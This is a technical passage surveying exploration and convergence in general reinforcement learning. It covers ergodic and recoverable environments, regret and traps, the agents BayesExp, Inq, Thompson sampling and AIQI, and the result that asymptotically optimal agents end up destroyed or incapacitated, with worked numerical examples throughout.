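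A small example, which is not theirs, shows why. Tomorrow you can have a treat that gives 1 unit of pleasure and later does 0.8, 1.5 or 5 units of harm, each equally likely. Today you weigh pleasure and harm equally, but tomorrow you will count harm at half its size. If you stay ignorant, you will expect about 2.43 units of harm tomorrow and count it as 1.22, so you will abstain. If you learn the truth, you will have the treat when the harm is 0.8 or 1.5. By today's standards you gain 0.2 in the first case and lose 0.5 in the second, so the free information has an expected value of –0.1. If you could trust yourself to have the treat only when the harm was 0.8, the information would be worth about 0.07.

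In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, ignorance of this kind leaves the person better off than learning everything would. But people may also choose ignorance for worse reasons. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of subjects ignored free information about calories, and those at risk then ate significantly more. The paper interprets their ignorance as an excuse for overindulging.

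A swimmer that doubts itself can also refuse useful information. Suppose it could test itself in a shallow pool, where it can't drown. The test takes one step without reward and reveals whether the agent would swim across. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a probability of 0.4 that it would, the test has value

$$0.95 \times (0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5) = 0.665$$

if the agent can rely on itself to act on the result. That is more than the 0.5 it gets by staying. But if its self-model predicts that it will stay ashore whatever happens in the pool, the test has value 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and the agent refuses it. Carrillo and Mariotti's person fears that a later self would misuse the information, whereas the swimmer expects that its later self wouldn't use it at all. The swimmer is wrong about this, because after a successful test jumping would have value 1, and it would jump.

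## Which assumptions make convergence possible?

Most proofs that a reinforcement learning agent eventually acts well assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Such an agent has much less reason to avoid exploring. Versions of this assumption differ in what they exclude, and some help only an agent that becomes more patient over time.

### Ergodic and communicating environments

Leike calls a Markov decision process ergodic if, under every policy, the expected number of steps from any state to any other is finite. The agent then eventually visits every state, whatever it does. The process is weakly communicating if, for any two states, at least one policy gets from the first to the second in a finite expected time. The agent can then reach every state, but only if it follows a suitable policy.

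Suppose an environment has two rooms, and the agent can stay or switch. If the floor is slippery and each action has the opposite effect one time in ten, the environment is ergodic, because no policy can keep the agent in one room for more than ten steps on average. If the actions always work, the environment is communicating but not ergodic, because an agent that always stays never sees the other room. If the door opens only from one side, the environment is neither communicating nor ergodic.

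Requiring an environment to be ergodic or communicating rules out traps, but it also rules out harmless irreversible choices. For example, a start room could have exits to two identical rooms, each of which gives a reward of 1 at every step and has no way back. No choice here can do any damage, but the environment is neither ergodic nor communicating.

Not everyone uses these terms the same way. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, call a Markov decision process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, which is closer to Leike's "communicating". The next theorem needs only this weaker sense.

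### When a Bayes-optimal agent converges

Ergodicity guarantees at most that the agent visits every state, not that it tries every action in each state. For example, a bandit has only one state, so it is ergodic in every sense, but a Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed discount factor can still abandon the better arm forever.

Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* assumes that every environment the agent considers is an ergodic Markov decision process with finitely many states, that the true environment is one of them, and that the agent's effective horizon grows without bound as it ages. For any prior that gives each candidate environment some weight, the Bayes-optimal policy is then strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, which means that its shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero with probability 1.

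The proof uses the self-optimising theorem, by which the Bayes-optimal policy does well if other policies come close to optimal in every candidate environment. Here, a policy can do so by ignoring everything the agent has learned before step $t$, exploring from scratch for $\sqrt{t}$ steps, and then acting on what it finds. This works for large $t$ because learning a finite ergodic environment to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, which $\sqrt{t}$ eventually exceeds. *Ergodic MDPs Admit Self-Optimising Policies* (Legg and Hutter, 2004) also covers this part of the argument.

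The exploring policy loses reward while exploring, but this loss shrinks as the horizon grows. With weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the next $n$ steps after step $t$ have a share $n/(t+n)$ of the remaining weight. Exploring for 100 steps at step 10,000 therefore loses at most 1% of the value, and exploring for 1,000 steps at step 1,000,000 loses at most 0.1%. With $\gamma = 0.95$, by contrast, the next 100 steps have 99.4% of the remaining weight at any step.

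Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof for these horizons relied on rewards that take as long to find as the agent has already been running. In a finite ergodic environment, the time needed to explore doesn't depend on the agent's age, so rewards can't keep taking that long to find as the agent gets older.

A small example shows why the theorem needs both conditions. An agent has a safe action that pays 0.5 and an untried action that either pays 1 every time or breaks a machine. A broken machine pays nothing, and each step of the outage, including the first, has a 1% chance of being the last. An outage lasts 100 steps on average, but it always ends, so both hypotheses are ergodic in the weaker sense. The agent needs the following credence in the good hypothesis before it will try the new action:

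| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Value after a failure | Credence needed | Credence needed if failure is a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.080 | 0.457 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.455 | 0.083 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.495 | 0.0098 | 0.5 |

With $\gamma$ fixed at 0.95, an agent with credence 0.4 never tries the action, even though every environment it considers is ergodic. Leike notes that with a bounded horizon, a prior much like the dogmatic one can lock the agent into a bad policy even in this class. If the agent's horizon keeps growing, which corresponds to moving down the table, it eventually tries the action however small its credence. But if failure is a trap, a growing horizon doesn't help, because the credence needed stays at 0.5.

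### Regret, heaven and hell

Asymptotic optimality forgives an agent for falling into a trap, but regret doesn't. The regret of a policy $\pi$ after $m$ steps in environment $\mu$ is the reward it has lost compared with the best policy for those steps:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right]$$

Rewards are not discounted, and both policies start from the first step. Regret is sublinear if $R_m/m$, the average loss per step, goes to zero. Leike calls a class of environments learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in all of them.

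Bandits are learnable, and with $k$ arms and $m$ rounds, the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee grows roughly as $\sqrt{km}$. For ten arms and a million rounds, this is about 3,200, ignoring constant factors. Communicating environments with finitely many states are also learnable, but regret depends on the diameter $d$, the largest average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, worst-case regret over $m$ steps is at least on the order of $\sqrt{SAdm}$. With two states, two actions and a million steps, that is about 20,000 if $d$ is 100 and 200,000 if $d$ is 10,000. A trap makes the diameter infinite because the agent cannot get back out.

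Any class that contains both HeavenHell environments is unlearnable. Suppose an agent takes action 0 first with probability $p$. Its expected regret after $m$ steps is $pm$ in the environment where action 0 leads to hell, and $(1-p)m$ in the other. These add up to $m$, so the agent's expected regret is at least $m/2$ in at least one of the environments. Both environments are computable, so no agent can have sublinear regret in all computable environments.

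Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, treats traps as the central obstacle to learnability and defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow at least linearly. Kosoy's example resembles HeavenHell, except that the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step in its starting state until it takes the fatal action. The fatal action differs between the two environments.

Kosoy separates traps from recoverable mistakes by letting the discount factor approach 1. An action is safe if, in this limit, it preserves the best value the agent could have had. In the outage example, as the discount factor rises, the value after a failure increases from 0.080 to 0.455 to 0.495 and approaches 0.5, the best available when the new action is bad. The failure is therefore not a trap in this sense, even though an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ treats it almost like a trap.

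### Episodes and resets

Kosoy describes two common ways to prove regret bounds despite this obstacle. One is to assume there are no traps, and the other is to divide time into episodes.

In the simplest episodic setting, the environment returns to its starting state after each episode. If HeavenHell restarts every ten steps, an agent that chooses hell in the first episode loses ten rewards. If it chooses heaven in every later episode, its total regret never exceeds 10. But a reset must undo everything that matters. If an operator puts a robot back at its starting point but leaves a broken vase on the floor, the next episode doesn't begin in the same state.

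Resets make traps temporary, so a Bayes-optimal agent risks less by exploring. If failure loses the agent ten steps of reward instead of all future reward, the credence in success it needs before giving up a safe reward of 0.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.286 at $\gamma = 0.95$, and to about 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.999$. Even so, resets don't guarantee that an agent with a fixed discount explores enough.

The other episodic approach changes how regret is counted instead of physically resetting the environment. In each episode, it compares the agent with a policy that behaved exactly as the agent did in all earlier episodes and acts optimally only in the current one. Suppose the agent enters hell in the first of 100 episodes of ten steps each. Its regret is 1,000 by the usual count but 10 by the episodic count, because from the second episode on, even the best policy starts in hell and gets no reward.

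An algorithm can therefore have sublinear regret by this count even after falling into a trap. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random.

### Recoverability

Ergodicity and communication concern states, but what an agent needs to recover is reward. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, state this as a condition that also applies to environments that aren't Markov. An environment $\mu$ is recoverable if

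$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_{\mu}\bigl[V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\bigl[V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t})\bigr]\,\right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The first term is the future value for an agent that has acted optimally from the beginning. The second is the future value for an agent that followed some other policy $\pi$ and switches to the optimal one at step $t$. The condition requires the gap between them to go to zero as $t$ grows, even for the worst $\pi$.

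The start room with two identical exits is recoverable under any discount, because every history leaves the agent equally well off. HeavenHell is not recoverable, because an agent in heaven is always better off by 1 than an agent in hell.

Whether an environment is recoverable can also depend on the discount. Suppose that one of two rooms gives a reward of 1 per step, the other gives nothing, and switching to the better room takes one step that earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.95$, that step always carries 5% of the remaining weight, so the best value an agent can achieve from the worse room stays 0.05 below the best value from the better room, and the environment isn't recoverable. Leike and colleagues suggest weighting step $t$ by $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ instead. One step then carries about 0.5% of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 0.05% at step 1,000,000, so the gap shrinks toward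 zero. They show that with any growing horizon, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent observes those states only partially.

Their main theorem about regret has three conditions:

- The true environment is recoverable.
- The policy is asymptotically optimal in mean, so its expected shortfall goes to zero.
- The discount weights are always positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

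Under these conditions, the policy's regret is sublinear. Recoverability ensures that the agent's past mistakes hardly reduce the best value it can still achieve, and optimality in mean ensures that the agent comes close to this value. So from some step $t_0$ on, no other policy's discounted future reward exceeds the agent's by more than some small $\varepsilon$.

The last part of the proof turns this statement about discounted reward into one about total reward. If $H_m(\varepsilon)$ is the effective horizon at step $m$, regret is at most

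$$\varepsilon\,(m+1) + (1-\varepsilon)\,t_0 + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,H_m(\varepsilon).$$

For example, let $m$ be a million, $t_0$ be 10,000 and $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. With the weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, the horizon is about 9,230 steps, and the bound is about 29,300, or 2.9% of the maximum possible reward. The theorem doesn't give a value for $t_0$, so we can't use it to predict how soon the loss becomes small.

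The discount conditions prevent the agent from neglecting rewards that count toward regret. If some steps had zero weight, the agent could waste all of them without affecting its value. If the horizon grew in proportion to the agent's age, it might repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its life exploring.

Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret. Suppose it can choose between a reward of 0.5 per step forever and a reward of 1 per step for 20 steps, followed by hell, where the reward is always 0. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the second option has a normalized discounted value of 0.64, compared with 0.5 for the first, so the optimal policy takes the second. After 1,000 steps this policy has earned a total reward of 20, while the first option would have earned 500.

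The converse of the theorem is false. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit with one arm that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. A policy that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses a total reward of 20 in the first million steps. But with $\gamma = 0.95$, its value is at least 0.05 below the optimal value at each of those steps, so it isn't optimal in mean.

Ryabko and Hutter had earlier proposed a related condition, value-stability, for agents that care about their undiscounted average reward over an unlimited lifetime. An environment is value-stable if, after any $k$ actions, an agent that then learns which environment it is in can limit its total loss, compared with an agent that always acted optimally, to an amount that becomes negligible relative to $k$ as $k$ grows. For example, the loss could be $\sqrt{k}$ but not $k/2$.

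Ryabko and Hutter proved that for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best possible average reward in all of them. When the environments are deterministic, the policy acts as if it were in the first environment in the class that fits its history, but it also keeps testing others in which a higher average reward would be possible. If it can't get close to that reward, it rejects the environment being tested. Value-stability keeps the reward lost to these tests small enough that the policy still achieves the best possible average. Every finite ergodic Markov decision process is value-stable, and so are some environments that can't be described with a finite set of states.

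The conditions compare as follows:

| Assumption | What it excludes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic, in Leike's sense | Traps, one-way doors and states the agent could avoid forever | Every policy keeps visiting every state |
| Communicating | Traps and one-way doors | With finitely many states and a growing horizon, a Bayes-optimal agent that considers only such environments becomes strongly optimal |
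| Full resets | Consequences that outlast an episode | A mistake costs at most one episode |
| Recoverable | Mistakes whose cost doesn't fade with time | With a suitable discount, optimality in mean gives sublinear regret |
| Value-stable | Histories whose lasting cost grows in proportion to their length | One policy earns the best average reward throughout a countable class |

### The world and the agent's beliefs

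Hutter's theorem requires every environment in the agent's mixture to be ergodic, which means the agent must be certain that its world is safe. AIXI's mixture includes environments with every computable kind of trap, so the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI even when its actual environment is ergodic.

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.9, and another action has a 5% chance of giving a reward of 1 forever. A 1% credence that the second action leads to a trap is enough to stop even a very patient agent from trying it. If the designer removed the trap from the agent's hypotheses and rescaled the probabilities of the others, an agent with $\gamma = 0.999$ would try the action immediately.

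However, the designer would need to be right that the world has no traps. An agent that considers only ergodic environments gives every trap probability zero, and no warning sign can raise that probability. If it is also patient, it will try anything that might bring a lasting improvement. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent in a world with traps, because the true environment isn't among its hypotheses.

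Recoverability, by contrast, is a condition on the true environment alone. The theorem also requires the agent to be optimal in mean, and a Bayes-optimal agent may not be. Every bandit is recoverable, but AIXI with a dogmatic prior can pull a bad arm forever, so its regret grows linearly. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment, so it has sublinear regret if that environment is recoverable, even if many of its hypotheses contain traps.

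Leike concludes that a suitable choice of weights can make any Bayesian mixture over non-recoverable environments dogmatic. The exceptions are classes of environments in which some policy approaches optimal behaviour whatever has happened before, as in Hutter's theorem. In those classes, the agent converges with any positive weights.

### Does ergodicity hide the danger?

Cohen and colleagues criticize much of reinforcement learning for avoiding the problem of dangerous exploration by assuming that environments are ergodic. They compare this with the common assumption that noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse with real noise, but an algorithm designed for ergodic environments can fail catastrophically in a real one, because the assumption excludes catastrophes. They suggest that assuming ergodicity may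 have led research on safe exploration "entirely astray".

They also concede that simplifying assumptions often help researchers find methods that work in practice. They add that their own results in one sense justify assuming ergodicity, since they show how poor an agent's prospects are without it.

Many practical systems explore by taking single random actions, which rarely uncovers a reward that requires a long sequence of unusual actions. Leike concludes from his results on Thompson sampling, including the theorem for recoverable environments, that an agent should explore for a whole effective horizon at a time. This is useful advice for a program that plays video games, because every game restarts. For a robot near a cliff, exploring for longer could just as easily mean moving closer to the edge, and the theorem provides no way to locate the edge.

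The assumption is therefore reasonable where designers have independent grounds for it, such as a simulator they can restart. Kosoy considers it unacceptable for controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery when no simulation captures everything that matters. An agent can avoid traps in such cases only if it has prior knowledge about them. Kosoy doesn't think this is too much to require, because people already have such knowledge for any task they can do themselves. But much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as a formal prior for the agent, so Kosoy prefers to let the agent ask an advisor to act when it isn't sure an action is safe.

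## What does forced exploration achieve, and what does it cost?

Even without an advisor or a guarantee that the world has no traps, a designer can make an agent explore more than it would choose to based on its beliefs. Researchers have designed several such agents and proved that they eventually act optimally, or nearly so, from whatever situation they have reached. But Cohen and colleagues proved that in a dangerous world, an agent that explores this much will either be destroyed or become unable to destroy itself.

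A choice between one known and one untried action is a useful test for each design. The known action always gives a reward of 0.5. The untried one either gives a reward of 1 forever or is a trap that gives 0 forever. A Bayes-optimal agent with credence 0.4 that the untried action is the good one never tries it.

### Exploring for information

BayesExp and Inq both explore in order to learn which environment they are in. They measure learning by information gain, which is the distance between the agent's credences before and after it sees some new history $h'$:

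$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid hh')\,\log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid hh')}{w(\nu \mid h)}$$

In the test problem, the agent gains $\log_2(1/0.4)$, or 1.32 bits, if it finds out that the action is good, and 0.74 bits if it finds out that the action is a trap. The expected gain from one try is therefore 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.6 × 0.74 ≈ 0.97 bits. Noise doesn't count as information. For example, an agent that knows a coin is fair learns nothing from watching the tosses, even though it can't predict them.

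BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy. But if the most informative policy has an expected information gain above some threshold, BayesExp follows that policy for a whole effective horizon, ignoring reward. The threshold slowly falls to zero. In the test problem, staying with the known action never reduces the 0.97 bits the agent expects to gain from the other action, so BayesExp tries the other action once the threshold falls below 0.97.

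Greater certainty that an action is fatal only delays the attempt. If the agent is 99% sure that the action is fatal, the expected information gain is still 0.081 bits, and the threshold eventually falls below that too. The gain would be the same if the agent were 99% sure that the action was good, because information gain doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good or bad.

An agent whose initial uncertainty is finite can't keep learning at a fixed rate forever. If its prior has an entropy of 10 bits, it can expect at most 1,000 bursts of exploration that are each expected to yield more than 0.01 bits. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a burst at that threshold lasts 90 steps. The bursts become rare enough for BayesExp to be weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) also proved that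 combining a Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one can achieve the best possible worst-case limit on how much experience an agent needs.

BayesExp commits to each burst, so its value drops whenever one begins. Inq avoids these drops by deciding again at every step. For each length $m$, it finds the $m$-step expedition with the highest expected information gain, $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_m$, and takes the expedition's next action with probability

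$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_m\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses. It does the same for expeditions it could have started up to $m-1$ steps ago, so that it has some chance of finishing one. The fraction in the formula keeps all these probabilities from adding up to more than 1.

With $\eta = 1$, an Inq that is 99% sure the action is fatal takes it with probability at least 0.081 at each step, and has a 99% chance of taking it within 55 steps. Long expeditions are much rarer. The probability of following a particular ten-step expedition is at most 1/1,100 at each step, so the chance of ten such draws in a row is below one in $10^{30}$. The proof that Inq is strongly optimal requires only a positive chance, and it gives no estimate of how long learning takes.

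Inq's exploration also fades because the amount it can learn is limited. Cohen and colleagues slightly change the usual simplicity weights to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$ so that the prior has finite entropy. They then show that the expected sum of $\rho^{m+1}$ over all steps, where $\rho$ is the probability of starting a given $m$-step expedition, is at most $m\eta$ times the prior's entropy, divided by the true environment's prior weight. For two equally likely hypotheses, $\eta = 1$ and one-step expeditions, this limit is 2. The expected number of steps at which Inq has at least a 10% probability of starting such an expedition is therefore at most 200.

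The theorem requires a bounded horizon. If the horizon keeps growing, the agent may start to care about more distant consequences faster than it can learn about them. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

### Exploring for reward

An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment consistent with its evidence. If a hypothesis it hasn't ruled out predicts more reward from exploring than from the known options, the agent explores until the evidence refutes that hypothesis. In the test problem, it tries the new action immediately, however small its credence in the good hypothesis.

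Sunehag and Hutter (2012) proved in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that optimistic agents are asymptotically optimal in any finite class of environments, and in any compact class (roughly, one that finitely many environments can approximate to any accuracy). With finitely many hypotheses, the agent eventually stops acting on those that overestimate its reward.

In an infinite class, an agent's optimism may never run out. This happens with the earlier environments $\nu_i$, in which a second action starts to give a reward of 1 at step $i$, and $\nu_\infty$, in which it never does. In $\nu_\infty$, an optimistic agent tries the second action at step 1 and gets nothing. This refutes $\nu_1$, but in $\nu_2$ the action gives a reward of 1 from the next step on, so the agent tries again. It repeats this forever and never gets the 0.5 it could have had from the safe action. In *Rationality,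 Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) later studied agents that can hold only a limited number of hypotheses at a time.

Thompson sampling works in any countable class of environments. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, and follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon before drawing again. If the drawn environment overstates the available reward, following its policy exposes the error. If the policy turns out to be good, the rewards are evidence against hypotheses that predicted less.

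In the test problem, the agent has a 0.4 probability of trying the new action on each draw. Its credences don't change while it stays with the known action, so it has a 99.4% chance of trying the new one within ten draws. Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean under any discount. They left open whether it is also weakly optimal, though several later papers say it is.

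Thompson sampling can be wasteful. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one arm of a bandit always gives a reward slightly below 1, say 0.99. Exactly one of 100 other arms gives a reward of 1, and the rest give nothing. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the Bayes-optimal agent keeps pulling the first arm and loses a total of 1 over 100 steps. Thompson sampling tries the other arms one after another and loses about 50, even if it spends only one step on each.

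Now suppose a sign names the good arm, and reading it takes one step. An agent that knew its environment would never need the sign, so Thompson sampling never follows a policy that includes reading it. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, describes this as a weakness that Thompson sampling shares with optimism, because neither method takes an action known to be inferior, however informative. An information-seeking agent would read the sign, which provides 6.64 bits, compared with 0.081 for trying one arm. But it would also study parts of the environment that it already knows to be worthless.

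Exploration potential measures only uncertainty that affects reward. Leike proved that an agent becomes asymptotically optimal if and only if its exploration potential goes to zero. In the test problem, exploration potential stayed at 0.24 for the agent that never tried the new action. Trying the action once brings it to zero, even if the try is fatal.

Thompson sampling can also behave almost exactly like AIXI. Hutter's class of environments contains the mixture $\xi$ itself, so a designer can give $\xi$ a weight of 0.99. That weight never changes, so 99% of the draws lead to Bayes-optimal behaviour. Such an agent can get nearly the highest Legg-Hutter score and still be optimal in mean, because the other draws keep it exploring.

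### AIQI and a fixed rate of random actions

Taking occasional random actions is much simpler than any of these methods, but it can fail if the actions become too rare. Suppose a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ will explore at only one of these steps on average, even if it runs forever, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that never lowers its exploration rate avoids this problem. *A Model-Free Universal AI*, a February 2026 paper by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, introduces such an agent, AIQI ("Universal AI with Q-Induction"). AIXI predicts every percept and plans with those predictions, whereas AIQI has no model of its environment and predicts only the discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps if it takes a given action. Like the version of Self-AIXI with random actions, it explores with probability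 $\tau$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

AIQI can check a prediction only after $H$ steps. It therefore inserts past returns into its record only once every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$, so that they are complete by the time it needs them. It uses $N$ predictors, each with a different starting point, so that one is ready at every step. It also rounds returns down to multiples of $1/M$.

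The main theorem says that, for suitable settings, AIQI's shortfall eventually stays within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ with probability 1. The exploration rate must satisfy

$$\tau \le \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this rate is 0.001, or one random action per thousand steps. The other settings are then $H = 66$, $M \geq 1{,}000$ and $N \geq 104$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the rate must be ten times lower, because the losses from random actions add up over a longer horizon. The theorem also requires a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses must include the true distribution of its own returns. A reflective oracle makes this possible.

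AIQI learns the value of whatever policy produced its history, so it may not learn well from a history produced by someone else. Suppose a task has two steps. Choosing 1 both times gives a reward of 1, choosing 1 only at the first step gives 0, and any other first choice gives 0.2. If AIQI watches a player who starts with 1 but then chooses it again only 10% of the time, it values starting with 1 at 0.1, before discounting, and avoids it. AIXI would learn the rules from the same history and choose 1 twice. The paper uses a longer version of this task to prove that AIQI, unlike AIXI, is not self-optimising.

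With $\tau = 0.001$ and two actions, AIQI takes the untried action in the test problem with probability at least 0.0005 per step. If that action is fatal, AIQI has less than a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 steps. Dividing $\tau$ by ten would make it last about ten times as long.

| Agent | What triggers exploration | How long it lasts | What it attains |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Expected information gain above a falling threshold | One effective horizon | Weak optimality, if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
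| Optimistic agent | A surviving hypothesis that promises more reward | Until evidence refutes the hypothesis | Asymptotic optimality in finite and compact classes |
| Thompson sampling | A random draw from the agent's credences | One effective horizon | Optimality in mean in any countable class |
| Inq | A random draw, likelier when there is more to learn | One step, with a new draw each time | Strong optimality, if the horizon is bounded |
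| AIQI | A random draw with fixed probability $\tau$ | One step | A shortfall that stays within $\varepsilon$, given a grain of truth |

### An optimal agent must keep trying everything

All five designs eventually take the possibly fatal action in the test problem. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* shows that this behavior follows from asymptotic optimality in all computable environments, whatever the agent's design, given one assumption about the true environment.

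Under the No Heaven Assumption, no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. The environment may give the full reward infinitely often, but not at nearly every step of the agent's horizon. Without this assumption, an agent could find a way to get nearly full reward forever and then have no reason to look for anything better.

The central lemma, "Try Everything", applies to any computable plan, any number of steps $m$, and any situation that a program can recognise from the history. If the situation arises infinitely often, a strongly optimal agent follows the plan for $m$ steps from that situation infinitely often, with probability 1.

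To see why, suppose a robot passes a lever infinitely often but pulls it only three times. Now consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the fourth pull, then gives full reward forever. This environment is computable. The robot never pulls the lever a fourth time, so it sees the same percepts and acts the same way in both environments. In the second environment, it is one action away from a value of 1 every time it passes the lever. But by the No Heaven Assumption, the value of its own policy stays below 1 by some fixed amount, so its shortfall from the optimal value never goes to zero. The robot is therefore not strongly optimal.

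The same argument works for any number of pulls. It also extends to longer plans one step at a time. For example, an agent that carries out the first four steps of a plan infinitely often must also take the fifth infinitely often.

Cohen and colleagues then consider events that the agent could cause. They call such an event "accessible infinitely often" if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Suppose the event is the agent's destruction, and each attempt at the plan has a 1% chance of causing it. The agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%. By the lemma, the agent makes infinitely many attempts, so its chance of surviving them all is zero.

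Therefore, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, inaccessible means that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. The word wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing much of its power to act, since a person can seriously harm themselves even with a pen.

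The proof works for any definition of destruction, such as the agent never receiving reward again or losing all influence over its percepts. It does not establish when destruction would occur, so the agent might operate for a very long time first.

A similar theorem covers weakly optimal agents, but only for situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time. A weakly optimal agent could survive a danger that arises only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even if the world contains a heaven. AIQI has a looser guarantee than either kind of optimality, but it also tries everything, because its random actions give any $m$-step plan some fixed chance of being carried out whenever the situation arises.

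### Why a trapped agent passes the test

An agent in a trap has no shortfall, because every policy does equally badly there. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that destroyed itself at the first step would satisfy even the strong standard.

The gate that leads to heaven in environment $A$ and to hell in environment $B$ shows why the standard pushes agents into traps. An agent that stays outside forever fails in $A$, whereas one that enters has no shortfall afterwards in either environment. To pass in both, an agent must eventually enter, whatever it believes is on the other side.

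Leike and colleagues had stated the dilemma informally in 2017, writing that an agent in general either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. They also note that asymptotic optimality ignores any finite period at the start of the agent's life, so an agent can be lazy for a million steps and still be asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues consider their own result more substantial than the known tendency of low-regret algorithms to enter traps, because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret.

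### Experiments in small worlds

Aslanides and colleagues ran the first experiments on AIXI's variants in 2017, using grids of tiles. An agent starts in a corner and can move in four directions or stand still. It gets a reward of −1 for walking over an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. Each step on a dispenser gives it 100 with a fixed probability. The agent can see whether the neighbouring tiles are walls, but dispensers look like empty tiles.

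Exploring these grids means giving up some reward, but it is not dangerous. An agent on a dispenser that gives a reward half of the time receives 50 per step on average. If it leaves to look for one that gives a reward three quarters of the time, it receives 51 less per step during the search than if it had stayed, and 25 more per step afterwards. It therefore recovers the loss from a ten-step search after about 20 steps on the better dispenser.

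Even these worlds require large approximations. A 6 × 6 grid with only two kinds of tile has $2^{36}$ possible layouts, about 70 billion, which is too many to list in memory. Aslanides and colleagues therefore used agents that either knew the maze but not where the dispenser was, or held separate beliefs about each tile. They also replaced AIXI's unlimited planning with a random search of limited depth.

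Cohen, Catt and Hutter used the same software in 2019 to compare Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling. Each grid had one dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The agents planned six steps ahead with $\gamma = 0.99$, and the results were averages over 50 runs. On 10 × 10 grids, all three did about equally well. On 20 × 20 grids, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think this is because Thompson sampling often drew a hypothesis that put the dispenser more than six steps away. The agent then expected no reward within those six steps and moved at random, while the other two kept heading for unvisited tiles.

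In their 2020 experiments, Cohen and colleagues added traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. Each cell of a 10 × 10 grid contained a trap with probability 0.2, and the dispensers were at least five moves from the start. An agent that walks through ten cells without knowing where the traps are has about an 11% chance of avoiding them all. Over 20 runs, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into traps. An agent that left exploration to a mentor did better than all three.

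The comparison did not include a purely Bayes-optimal agent, but we can work out what one would do. The agents initially thought an unseen cell was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Moving into such a cell would therefore have an expected reward per step of at most 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 1 = −6.75, compared with 0 for staying put. If entering a cell was the only way to find out whether it held a trap, a Bayes-optimal agent would stay at the start forever, avoiding traps but earning no reward.

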